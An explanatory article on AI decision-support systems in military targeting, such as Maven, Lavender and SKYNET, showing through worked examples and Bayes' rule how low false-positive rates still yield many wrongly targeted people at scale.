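# How small error rates add up in AI-assisted military targeting

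## What does AI do in choosing military targets, and what counts as an error?

Military targeting means choosing whom or what to attack, deciding how to attack it, and checking the result. Over the past decade several armed forces, most visibly those of the United States and Israel, have started using artificial intelligence for this. Their software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and older intelligence files, and suggests people, buildings and vehicles as targets. A person still formally decides whether to attack. But with the software's help, a military can strike hundreds of targets in a day, sometimes more than a thousand, and at that volume even a small error rate can lead to many attacks on the wrong people or places.

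A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The same machine can work either way. The American Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without waiting for the operator.

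The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 that used computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to search drone footage of the Middle East. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven now merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and suggest which unit should strike each one and with what munition. In late 2024, Maven added Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. The US government later barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI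 and others in its place. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That figure covers commands of every kind, so presumably far fewer people use it to choose targets.

Israel's military uses several narrower tools. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, lists Fire Factory, which speeds up air strike planning; the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which deals with buildings and other fixed targets; and Lavender, which does similar work on human targets.

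### One building, step by step

Suppose an armed group may be storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The example is imaginary, but it follows the targeting steps that armed forces and researchers describe.

Militaries collect intelligence all the time, and much of the material about the town exists before anyone takes an interest in the warehouse. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) lists satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human informants, enemy documents and public sources among its inputs. People decide where to point the sensors, but they don't have time to look at everything that comes back. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026), the retired general Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because there were too few analysts.

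Detection is the step where AI most clearly does what people cannot. Image-recognition models mark lorries and crates in the drone footage. Other programs look for correlations, such as a phone that has visited several known rocket sites and also turns up at the warehouse. Blanchard and Bruun describe how the same method can flag a person whose daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Such a match is a reason to look harder at the warehouse, but it does not show that there are rockets inside.

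Nomination means putting the warehouse on a list. Maven generates and ranks such lists. Habsora, by the IDF's account, suggests that the analyst look into particular objects with a "greater potential" of a link to an armed group. How much more it does is disputed. Press reports have described a system that produces finished targets for analysts to confirm. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia doubts this and thinks it more likely that the software finds patterns and people build the target. If Habsora supplies leads that analysts expect to discard in large numbers, a high proportion of bad ones does little damage, but the same proportion would be disastrous in a list that analysts merely confirm. AI has not taken over nomination everywhere. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that American planners have recently put together most of their joint list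 of targets for air attack in Excel and PowerPoint, and have trouble keeping the versions at different headquarters consistent.

IDF rules require an analyst to independently examine the basis for Habsora's suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. The Jerusalem Post reports that recommendations that pass the analyst's check enter a "target bank". An entry can stay there until a war begins, so the check on our warehouse may be months old on the day of the attack.

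The next step is to estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. IDF procedures call for a separate assessment of each strike, based on all reasonably available information. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024), one Israeli software tool estimates how many civilians are in an area before an attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the data behind this tool and three others and concluded that all four rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

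There is little sign that militaries use AI for legal review. Sylvia writes that Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. The closest example Blanchard and Bruun mention is a chatbot that an American start-up has advertised for choosing munitions, supposedly trained partly on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict.

In both Israel and the United States, a commander approves targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US operations in the Middle East, has promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But a decision now takes little work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has described commanders going from a target to a strike plan in Maven by clicking on a screen.

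Striking a warehouse from the air needs a suitable munition, an aircraft that can carry it, a crew, tankers for refuelling and a route past the air defences. The standard American cycle for planning all this takes 72 hours. For artillery, Maven can send the target data and firing orders straight to the unit once a person has approved them. When the target is a person, software may also signal when to strike. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen individual reaches a given place.

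Assessment is the last step in the process and starts the next round. Maven can go through damage reports and produce new target lists in minutes. A damage report shows whether the warehouse is still standing but not whether it ever held rockets, and the next list can go out before anyone has established that. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

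### Wrong recommendations and other errors

The law of armed conflict determines what counts as an error. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The duty of precautions, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and limit civilian harm. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

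A recommendation can break the rule of distinction in several ways. It can name the wrong person, for instance because two men share a name or because a fighter has given his phone to a cousin. It can name the right person but get his status wrong, because he works as a clerk in an administration that the armed group runs, has left the group, or is wounded and out of the fight. It can also give the wrong place, or a place whose use has changed, such as the girls' school in Minab, Iran, which an American missile hit in February 2026 and which stood on land that was once part of a military base. In each case the law protects the person or object that the system has put forward, so the recommendation is an error. A commander who acts on it has not necessarily broken the law, since much depends on what the commander knew and verified.

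Two other kinds of error don't involve recommending the wrong target. The warehouse may hold rockets while forty uncounted people shelter in its cellar. It is still a military objective, but the estimate of civilian harm is far too low, and an attack that looked proportionate may kill dozens. The software may also miss a target, such as rockets stored in the building next door. This error doesn't cause a strike that kills civilians, but people may die when the group fires the rockets.

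A table makes the terms for counting errors easier to follow. In this hypothetical example, software examines 10,000 buildings, of which 2,000 are lawful targets.

| | Recommended | Not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 1,520 | 480 | 2,000 |
| Protected buildings | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,600 | 8,400 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of lawful targets among everything the system examines, here 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of lawful targets that the system finds, 1,520 out of 2,000, or 76%, so it misses 480. The false-positive rate is the share of protected buildings that it wrongly flags, 80 out of 8,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of recommendations that are right, 1,520 out of 1,600, or 95%. The error share is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the remaining 5%.

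The false-positive rate and the error share are based on the same 80 buildings but have different denominators, so an official could truthfully quote either 1% or 5% for this system. The table can be filled in only if someone finds out afterwards what the buildings really were. It also leaves out the people in the cellar, because it classifies targets as lawful or protected and doesn't record who is inside or nearby.

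### From 50 targets a year to 1,000 a day

Before 2019, Israel's air force would run out of known targets after a few weeks of fighting, according to Sylvia. That year the military set up a directorate of several hundred people to build up a stock of targets in advance with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time, said in a 2022 speech that Israel now produced as many targets in a month or two as it used to find in a year (JNS, *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did'*, 2022). In a 2023 interview, he said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021 and attacked half of them (Ynet, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports an estimate that 20 officers would produce 50 to 100 targets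 in 300 days, compared with about 200 in 10 to 12 days with the Gospel.

These figures imply increases of roughly six to twelve times, 700 times, and 50 to 120 times, so they almost certainly do not all measure the same thing. The increase was clearly large, but nobody can tell from these numbers how much of it is due to AI, because Kochavi's larger figure compares a quiet year with a few days of war, and hundreds of new staff arrived along with the software.

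Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the American figure that people quote most often. The corps's first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports a smaller reduction, to one-tenth of the staff, for planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq war. It also quotes a European general whose forces are moving from ten targets a day to 300 and would like to reach 3,000.

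In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign that began on February 28, 2026, as Defense One (2026) reported from military statements. They had struck about 6,000 after 13 days, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day. By comparison, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in the first weeks of its war in Gaza in 2023.

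These are all counts of strikes, which are a poor measure of how quickly the targets were chosen. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* that the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against the same set of targets. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli intelligence staff had also identified more than 5,000 new targets after the twelve-day war of June 2025. So the review of the first day's thousand targets was not necessarily hurried, although it could well have taken place long before the strikes.

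The time pressure is easier to see later in the campaign. Caine counted 4,000 of the 13,000 targets, about 105 a day, as dynamic, meaning they turned up when the aircraft were already in the air. Everything from detection to approval of such a target has to happen while the crew is flying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the established American procedure can handle only a limited number of dynamic targets, because planners keep few aircraft in reserve for them.

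O'Connor cites officials who said that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". If staff keep searching after that, they are presumably looking in places where lawful targets are rarer.

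## Why can an accurate system still produce many wrong targets?

Lawful targets are usually a small minority of the people and buildings that targeting software examines. Software that rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter will still do so many times if it scores hundreds of thousands of civilians. These mistakes can make up a large part of the target list because there are comparatively few fighters to find.

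### From the false-positive rate to the error share

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software scores 500,000 people in a territory and that 30,000 of them are lawful targets, a base rate of 6%. With a recall of 90%, the software flags 27,000 of those targets. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 4,700 of the 470,000 people whom the law protects. Of the 31,700 people flagged, 85% are lawful targets (the software's precision) and about one in seven is not, even though the software classifies 99% of protected people correctly.

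The same steps work for any numbers. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Among *N* people there are *bN* lawful targets, and the software finds *rbN* of them. There are (1 − *b*)*N* protected people, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of right names divided by the number of all names, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

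This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The base rate is the probability that someone is a lawful target before the software evaluates them. The flag is the evidence, and precision is the probability that they are a lawful target once they have been flagged.

| Lawful targets among 500,000 people | False-positive rate | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
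|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1% | 27,000 | 4,700 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 27,000 | 23,500 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 4,950 | 48% |

If only 5,000 of the 500,000 people are lawful targets, instead of 30,000, more than half of the software's list is wrong, even though its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. A developer who knows both rates exactly still can't tell a commander how many names are wrong without also knowing how many people in the area are lawful targets and how many are not.

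The calculation is easier with odds. With 30,000 lawful targets, the odds that a randomly chosen person is one are about 1 to 16. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, *r*/*f*, which here is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. This gives odds of nearly 6 to 1, the same 85% precision as before. With 5,000 lawful targets, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 90 to 99, slightly worse than even. To reach 95% precision, the software would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3% with 30,000 lawful targets and about 0.05% with 5,000. Better recall would hardly help, since finding all 30,000 lawful targets instead of 27,000 would raise precision only from 85% to 86%.

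The Lieber Institute at West Point cites a reported error rate of ten percent for Lavender. That figure could be a false-positive rate, which would mean 47,000 wrong names in the example with 30,000 lawful targets. It could instead be an error share, which would mean that one in ten names on the software's list was wrong, whatever the list's length.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge evidence. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's CIA handbook *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), uses a problem set in the Vietnam War. A fighter jet attacks an American reconnaissance flight at twilight, and the American pilot identifies the jet as Cambodian. Tests have shown that the pilot identifies jets correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese. People often answer that there is an 80% chance the jet was Cambodian.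 In 100 such encounters, however, the pilot would recognise 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of the 29 "Cambodian" sightings, or 41%, would be right.

Heuer asks readers who don't see the point to imagine those 100 cases. This is good advice in general, because working with counts instead of percentages is a known way to reduce base rate neglect, according to *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022). An officer who reads "4,700 wrong names" will probably judge a list better than one who reads "a 1% false-positive rate".

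### The last names on the list

Precision is an average over the whole list, and some names on it are much more likely to be wrong than others. The software gives each person a score, and someone sets the approval threshold, the score above which a name goes on the list. Lowering the threshold adds names with lower scores than those already there. If the scores are at all informative, a larger share of the added names will be wrong.

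The following list of 30,000 names is again an illustration. It starts with the 10,000 highest scores and grows by 10,000 at a time.

| Names | Wrong names in this tranche | Error share of this tranche | Error share of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 9% |
| 20,001 to 30,000 | 3,500 | 35% | 18% |

Extending the list from 20,000 to 30,000 names adds 6,500 lawful targets and 3,500 protected people. A commander might accept the full list on hearing that it is 82% right, but anyone who would reject a separate list that was 35% wrong has the same reason to reject this extension.

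Bayes' rule also explains why people can mistake scores near the threshold for strong evidence. Suppose the list comes from the population with 30,000 lawful targets and 470,000 protected people. A lawful target is then about 500 times as likely as a protected person to score in the top tranche, and about 29 times as likely to score in the bottom one. But protected people outnumber lawful targets by about 16 to 1, so a person in the bottom tranche still has a 35% chance of being protected.

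A headquarters that wants 3,000 targets a day instead of 300 has to take the extra ones from further down the list, where errors are more likely, unless it also gets better intelligence. A force that attacks its highest-scoring targets first has the same problem later in a campaign, when only lower-scoring ones remain. In both cases, the average accuracy of all targets attacked so far overstates the accuracy of the next batch.

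### Counting mistakes over many attacks

Suppose, again for illustration, that after all review 0.5% of a force's attacks are on the wrong target. In 1,000 attacks, the expected number of mistakes is 1,000 × 0.005, or five. The chance of no mistakes is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. So there is about a 99% chance of at least one mistake, and about a 98% chance of between one and ten.

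The 99% chance of at least one mistake assumes that mistakes are independent of one another. If many targets rely on the same bad source, mistakes cluster, so more days have none and a few have a great many, but the expected number is still five.

If 0.5% of attacks hit the wrong target, a unit that carries out ten attacks a month would expect one mistake every 20 months. A force that carries out 1,000 attacks a day would expect five mistakes every day, even if it checked each target just as well. On a day with five mistakes, its spokesperson could still truthfully say that 99.5% of attacks had hit the right target.

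Avoiding every mistake at this volume requires a very low error rate. A force needs a rate of about 0.07% to have an even chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 attacks. For 13,000 attacks, roughly the number of targets that American forces struck in 38 days in Iran, it needs a rate of about one in 19,000. No realistic targeting process is likely to be that accurate, with or without AI, so a force that attacks on this scale should assume in its planning that it will hit some wrong targets.

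### Axelsson and the intrusion alarms

Computer security researchers ran into this problem well before today's targeting software existed. Intrusion detection systems search a computer's logs for signs of a break-in and raise an alarm when they find any. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. If there were two attempted break-ins a day and each left traces in ten records, the base rate would be 20 in a million.

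Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, about 58% of its alarms would be genuine. But if it caught every intrusion with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor for these systems, and that some kinds of detector were far from the rates they needed.

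He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more activity while break-ins would not increase as fast. The same tends to happen when military surveillance covers more phones and buildings but there are no more fighters to find. If the software in the example with 30,000 lawful targets scored another 500,000 people, none of them lawful targets, it would add 5,000 wrong names, and precision would drop from 85% to 74%.

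Cybersecurity researchers were slow to learn this lesson. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), from the US Army Research Laboratory, found that the field still lacked a clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. The developers of a detector for malicious commands, described in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), got far more false positives than they expected and only later traced them to the base rate.

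Those developers still advised against pushing the false-positive rate much lower, because human analysts could sift out the false alarms, while a stricter detector would miss real attacks. That is sensible when a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. With a list of targets, accepting more false alarms is safe only if the people who check the list find the mistakes.

### The dispute over SKYNET

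In 2016 the base rate became the subject of a public argument about killing. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of 20 slides, dated June 2012, in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a search for al-Qaida couriers in Pakistan. Analysts had seven phones belonging to known couriers and looked for others that "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million phones, using 80 features drawn from records of calls and movements.

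To test the software, the analysts trained a classifier on six couriers at a time and checked whether it could find the seventh, using 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones for comparison. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then expanded the training data with phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

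In the Ars Technica article *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) multiplied the false-positive rate of 0.18% by 55 million and got 99,000 innocent people. They suggested that the software might have mislabelled thousands of people as terrorists, possibly leading to their deaths. For the lower rate of 0.008%, they got 15,000 by applying it to the whole population of Pakistan. Applying it to the 55 million phones that the NSA scored gives 4,400.

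Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the better version of the classifier would flag 500 couriers and 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10%. The earlier version would have a precision of 0.5%. Either list would be mostly couriers only if there were a very large number of them.

The data scientist Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, doubted the NSA's rates. He told Grothoff and Porup that the assessment would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had trained and tested on the same records. According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier in turn, so this objection does not seem to apply to the couriers. Ball also objected that the seven couriers came from one known cluster, whereas drawing 100,000 phones at random from 55 million breaks up most of the ties among ordinary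 people. That probably made the couriers stand out more in the test than they would in the country as a whole, and this objection is harder to answer. The 50% miss rate is also based on only seven couriers, so it amounts to three or four phones. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, Ball was milder, calling the algorithm good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

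Other critics thought the article had misunderstood what the software was for. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Just Security thought such scores were much more likely to be one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. A second NSA presentation that The Intercept published supports this because it lists the courier models next to many other signals, such as frequent changes of SIM card. An intelligence agency may also prefer to follow a courier to more important people.

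The death toll is another reason to doubt that the NSA's list was a kill list. Grothoff and Porup cite estimates that drones have killed 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000. Either people chose very few of the flagged phones as targets, or the flags had little to do with the strikes. The article concedes that "what happens after that, we don't know". It makes a strong case that the classifier would mislabel a great many people, but only a weak one that thousands of them were killed as a result.

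The slides also contain some real data on how quality changes down a list. The NSA had already "tasked", or chosen for surveillance, 6 of the 100 phones with the highest scores and 15 of the next 400. The share falls from 6% to just under 4%, as expected, but the numbers are too small to be sure that the fall is real. Both shares are many times higher than the 0.13% that random selection would give, so the scores did carry information. But the owner of a tasked phone was not necessarily a courier, and a phone that the NSA had not tasked could still belong to one.

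Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, analysts believed the highest-scoring one belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan often went to dangerous regions to interview insurgents. The slide lists his job at Al Jazeera but also labels him a member of al-Qaida. The software arguably did what its designers wanted by finding someone who travelled like a courier and met al-Qaida members. But the result would have been wrong as a recommendation to attack him unless there was separate evidence that he was a fighter, because journalists are civilians.

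### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot batteries made two deadly errors during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed their performance. Over 30 days, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In that time, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

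Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, explains that the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American batteries, so 18% were against friendly aircraft.

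Two shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties are a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per sortie, lower than either rate on the SKYNET slides. The rate per encounter was lower still. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft by the roughly 60 batteries in the field, and noted that "even very-low-probability failures" could lead to shoot-downs. The 18% is a rough figure because it rests on 11 cases, which are statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

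The board found that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been taught to trust the software. A heavy missile attack would require such a procedure, because many of the objects on the radar are hostile and there is little time. In Iraq almost everything in the air was friendly, so the same readiness to fire was dangerous. Failures of the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft increased the danger. The board recommended repairing that system and giving operators more control.

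The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that there was no reason ever to fire at an aircraft because the Iraqi air force was grounded. This is a base-rate argument, since if no enemy aircraft are flying, every aircraft the system recommends as a target is a mistake. But a rule against firing at aircraft would not have been enough, because the software had classified both aircraft as missiles. The batteries would have needed a stricter standard of evidence for treating anything as a missile.

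Aircraft are still at risk from friendly fire. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American F-16 crashed on December 4, 2026, after another American aircraft fired on it. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es that March, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The military is still investigating the F-16 crash, and it is too early to say whether software was involved.

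### Where the arithmetic misleads

Multiplying a false-positive rate by a whole population overstates the errors if the software examined only part of that population. George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, made this point to Grothoff and Porup about SKYNET. If the NSA had applied its classifier only to people closely connected to known suspects, lawful targets would have been much more common among them and the classifier would have made fewer mistakes. Danezis thought the words "+ Anchory Selectors" on one slide hinted that the NSA had done this. But the slides describe the Anchory phone numbers as extra training data and say that the classifier ran on all 55 million phones without following chains of calls from known suspects, so his point does not seem to apply to SKYNET.

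Filtering the population before using the software can greatly improve precision. In the illustration with 5,000 lawful targets among 500,000 people, precision was 48%. If analysts first narrow the population to 40,000 people with some tie to the armed group, including 4,000 of the lawful targets, the base rate rises from 1% to 10%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the software then produces 3,600 right names and 360 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. However, it identifies 900 fewer lawful targets than it would without the filter.

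The gain is smaller if the false-positive rate also rises, which it probably will, because the relatives, neighbours and business contacts of fighters resemble fighters in their calls and movements more than the average civilian does. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of the protected people in the narrower group, it would produce 3,600 wrong names, and precision would be 50%, about where it started. The NSA slides show how strongly such a rate can depend on the comparison group. The analysts' first and simplest method had an equal error rate (the point at which false alarms and misses are equally common) of 10% to 20% in early experiments, but it did "much worse" when they compared the couriers with phones that had been seen in Pakistan and never outside the Afghanistan-Pakistan region.

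A second piece of evidence works like a filter. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women have cancer, and the test finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Doctors then do more tests on these women, for whom the base rate is 7% instead of 1%. A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 39% if its errors were independent of the first test's. An analyst can achieve something similar by checking the software's suggestion against drone footage or an informant's report, as long as the new evidence doesn't come from the data that produced the suggestion.

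In some places the base rate is high from the start. Suppose nearly all civilians have fled a stretch of front line, and 950 of the 1,000 people still there are lawful targets. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate as high as 10%, the software would flag 855 lawful targets and 5 civilians, a precision of over 99%. Software that would be useless for finding fighters in a city might look excellent there, mostly because so few civilians are left. Each of the 50 remaining civilians would still have a 10% risk of being flagged.

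## What is known about the error rates of systems in use?

Armed forces often announce how many targets they have struck but almost never publish how often their software recommends the wrong ones. The best-known figure comes from the war in Gaza, where Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found that Lavender, the tool that scores people, was right 90% of the time. A few other figures, mostly from American officials and journalists, concern image-recognition software. None comes from a systematic check of past attacks.

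### How Lavender reportedly worked

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, gave the first detailed public account of the system. The investigation relies mainly on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war and spoke anonymously.

According to the officers, the software drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists features that such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. Many civilians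 also change phones and move house during a war.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026), interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and a large population whose status they don't know. The software finds what sets the confirmed group apart and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble it. A score of 80 therefore doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the person is a militant.

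This method is useful when nobody has a reliable list of civilians, but without such a list its errors are hard to measure. To calculate a false-positive rate, testers need people they know to be protected. They can't use the unlabelled population, because it includes militants nobody has identified yet. Testers therefore have to assume how many there are, much as the NSA assumed that none of its 100,000 random Pakistani phones belonged to a target.

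Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. +972 Magazine reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the software had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the list without asking why the software had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining check on identity was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could not catch a civilian man whom the software had flagged by mistake. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target.

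At its peak the list had 37,000 names. Its length depended on where officers set the approval threshold, and B. said they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets, because their superiors kept demanding more. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

### What 10% means

Staff sampled names that Lavender had already flagged and found 10% to be wrong, so that figure is an error share, the share of flagged names that are wrong. It can't be a false-positive rate, the share of protected people who are flagged, because a 10% rate would have put more than 220,000 protected people in Gaza on the list, about six times the number of names it contained.

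At an error share of 10%, 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. If Lavender scored all 2.3 million residents and roughly 40,000 of them were lawful targets, those 3,700 people made up only about 0.16% of the protected population.

The 0.16% rate is misleadingly low because the protected population includes small children, whom hardly any software would mistake for fighters. Suppose, for illustration, that only 500,000 of the people scored were men of fighting age and that 40,000 of these were lawful targets. If all the wrong names came from this group, the false-positive rate within it would be about 0.8%, five times as high.

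The estimate is also subject to sampling error. If "several hundred" meant 300, 30 wrong names would be compatible with a true error rate between 7% and 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people on the full list.

A bigger problem is that the sample came from the list at one time, but the threshold kept changing, and lower-scoring names are more often wrong. If the sampled list had 20,000 names with an error share of 10%, and the next 17,000 had an error share of 25%, the full list would contain 6,250 wrong names, or 17%. The 20,000 and the 25% are invented figures. The officers' accounts don't indicate that staff repeated the check each time the threshold changed.

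### What the check counted as right

+972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people who were not in the military wing at all. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer or a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it without being a lawful target.

The looser standard may have been in the software from the start. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the software partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The source worried that this made the software more likely to pick out other civilians who communicate in similar ways. The loose definition could also have distorted the check, because staff who reviewed the sample would have marked a civil defence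 worker as a correct result if they used the developers' definition.

If one in ten of the 33,300 supposedly correct names belonged to someone affiliated with Hamas who was not a lawful target, there would be another 3,330 wrong names. The total would be 7,030, and the error share would be 19% instead of 10%.

The staff presumably checked the names against Israel's own intelligence, much of it from the same surveillance that Lavender used, so they could have repeated its mistakes. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and that this happened often. A reviewer who saw only the phone's history might well have confirmed the name. The staff could also have counted a real militant as a mistake because they couldn't find enough evidence against him. Nobody outside the military can tell which effect was larger,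 but given the loose definition and the shared data, the true error rate was more likely above 10% than below it.

### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF told the Guardian, which had also received the officers' accounts, that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The IDF also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

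The denial that any such software exists is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by the head of AI and data science at Israel's Unit 8200. According to Human Rights Watch, he described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. +972 Magazine, which obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the same official, quotes him as saying his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He also emphasised that people made the final decisions.

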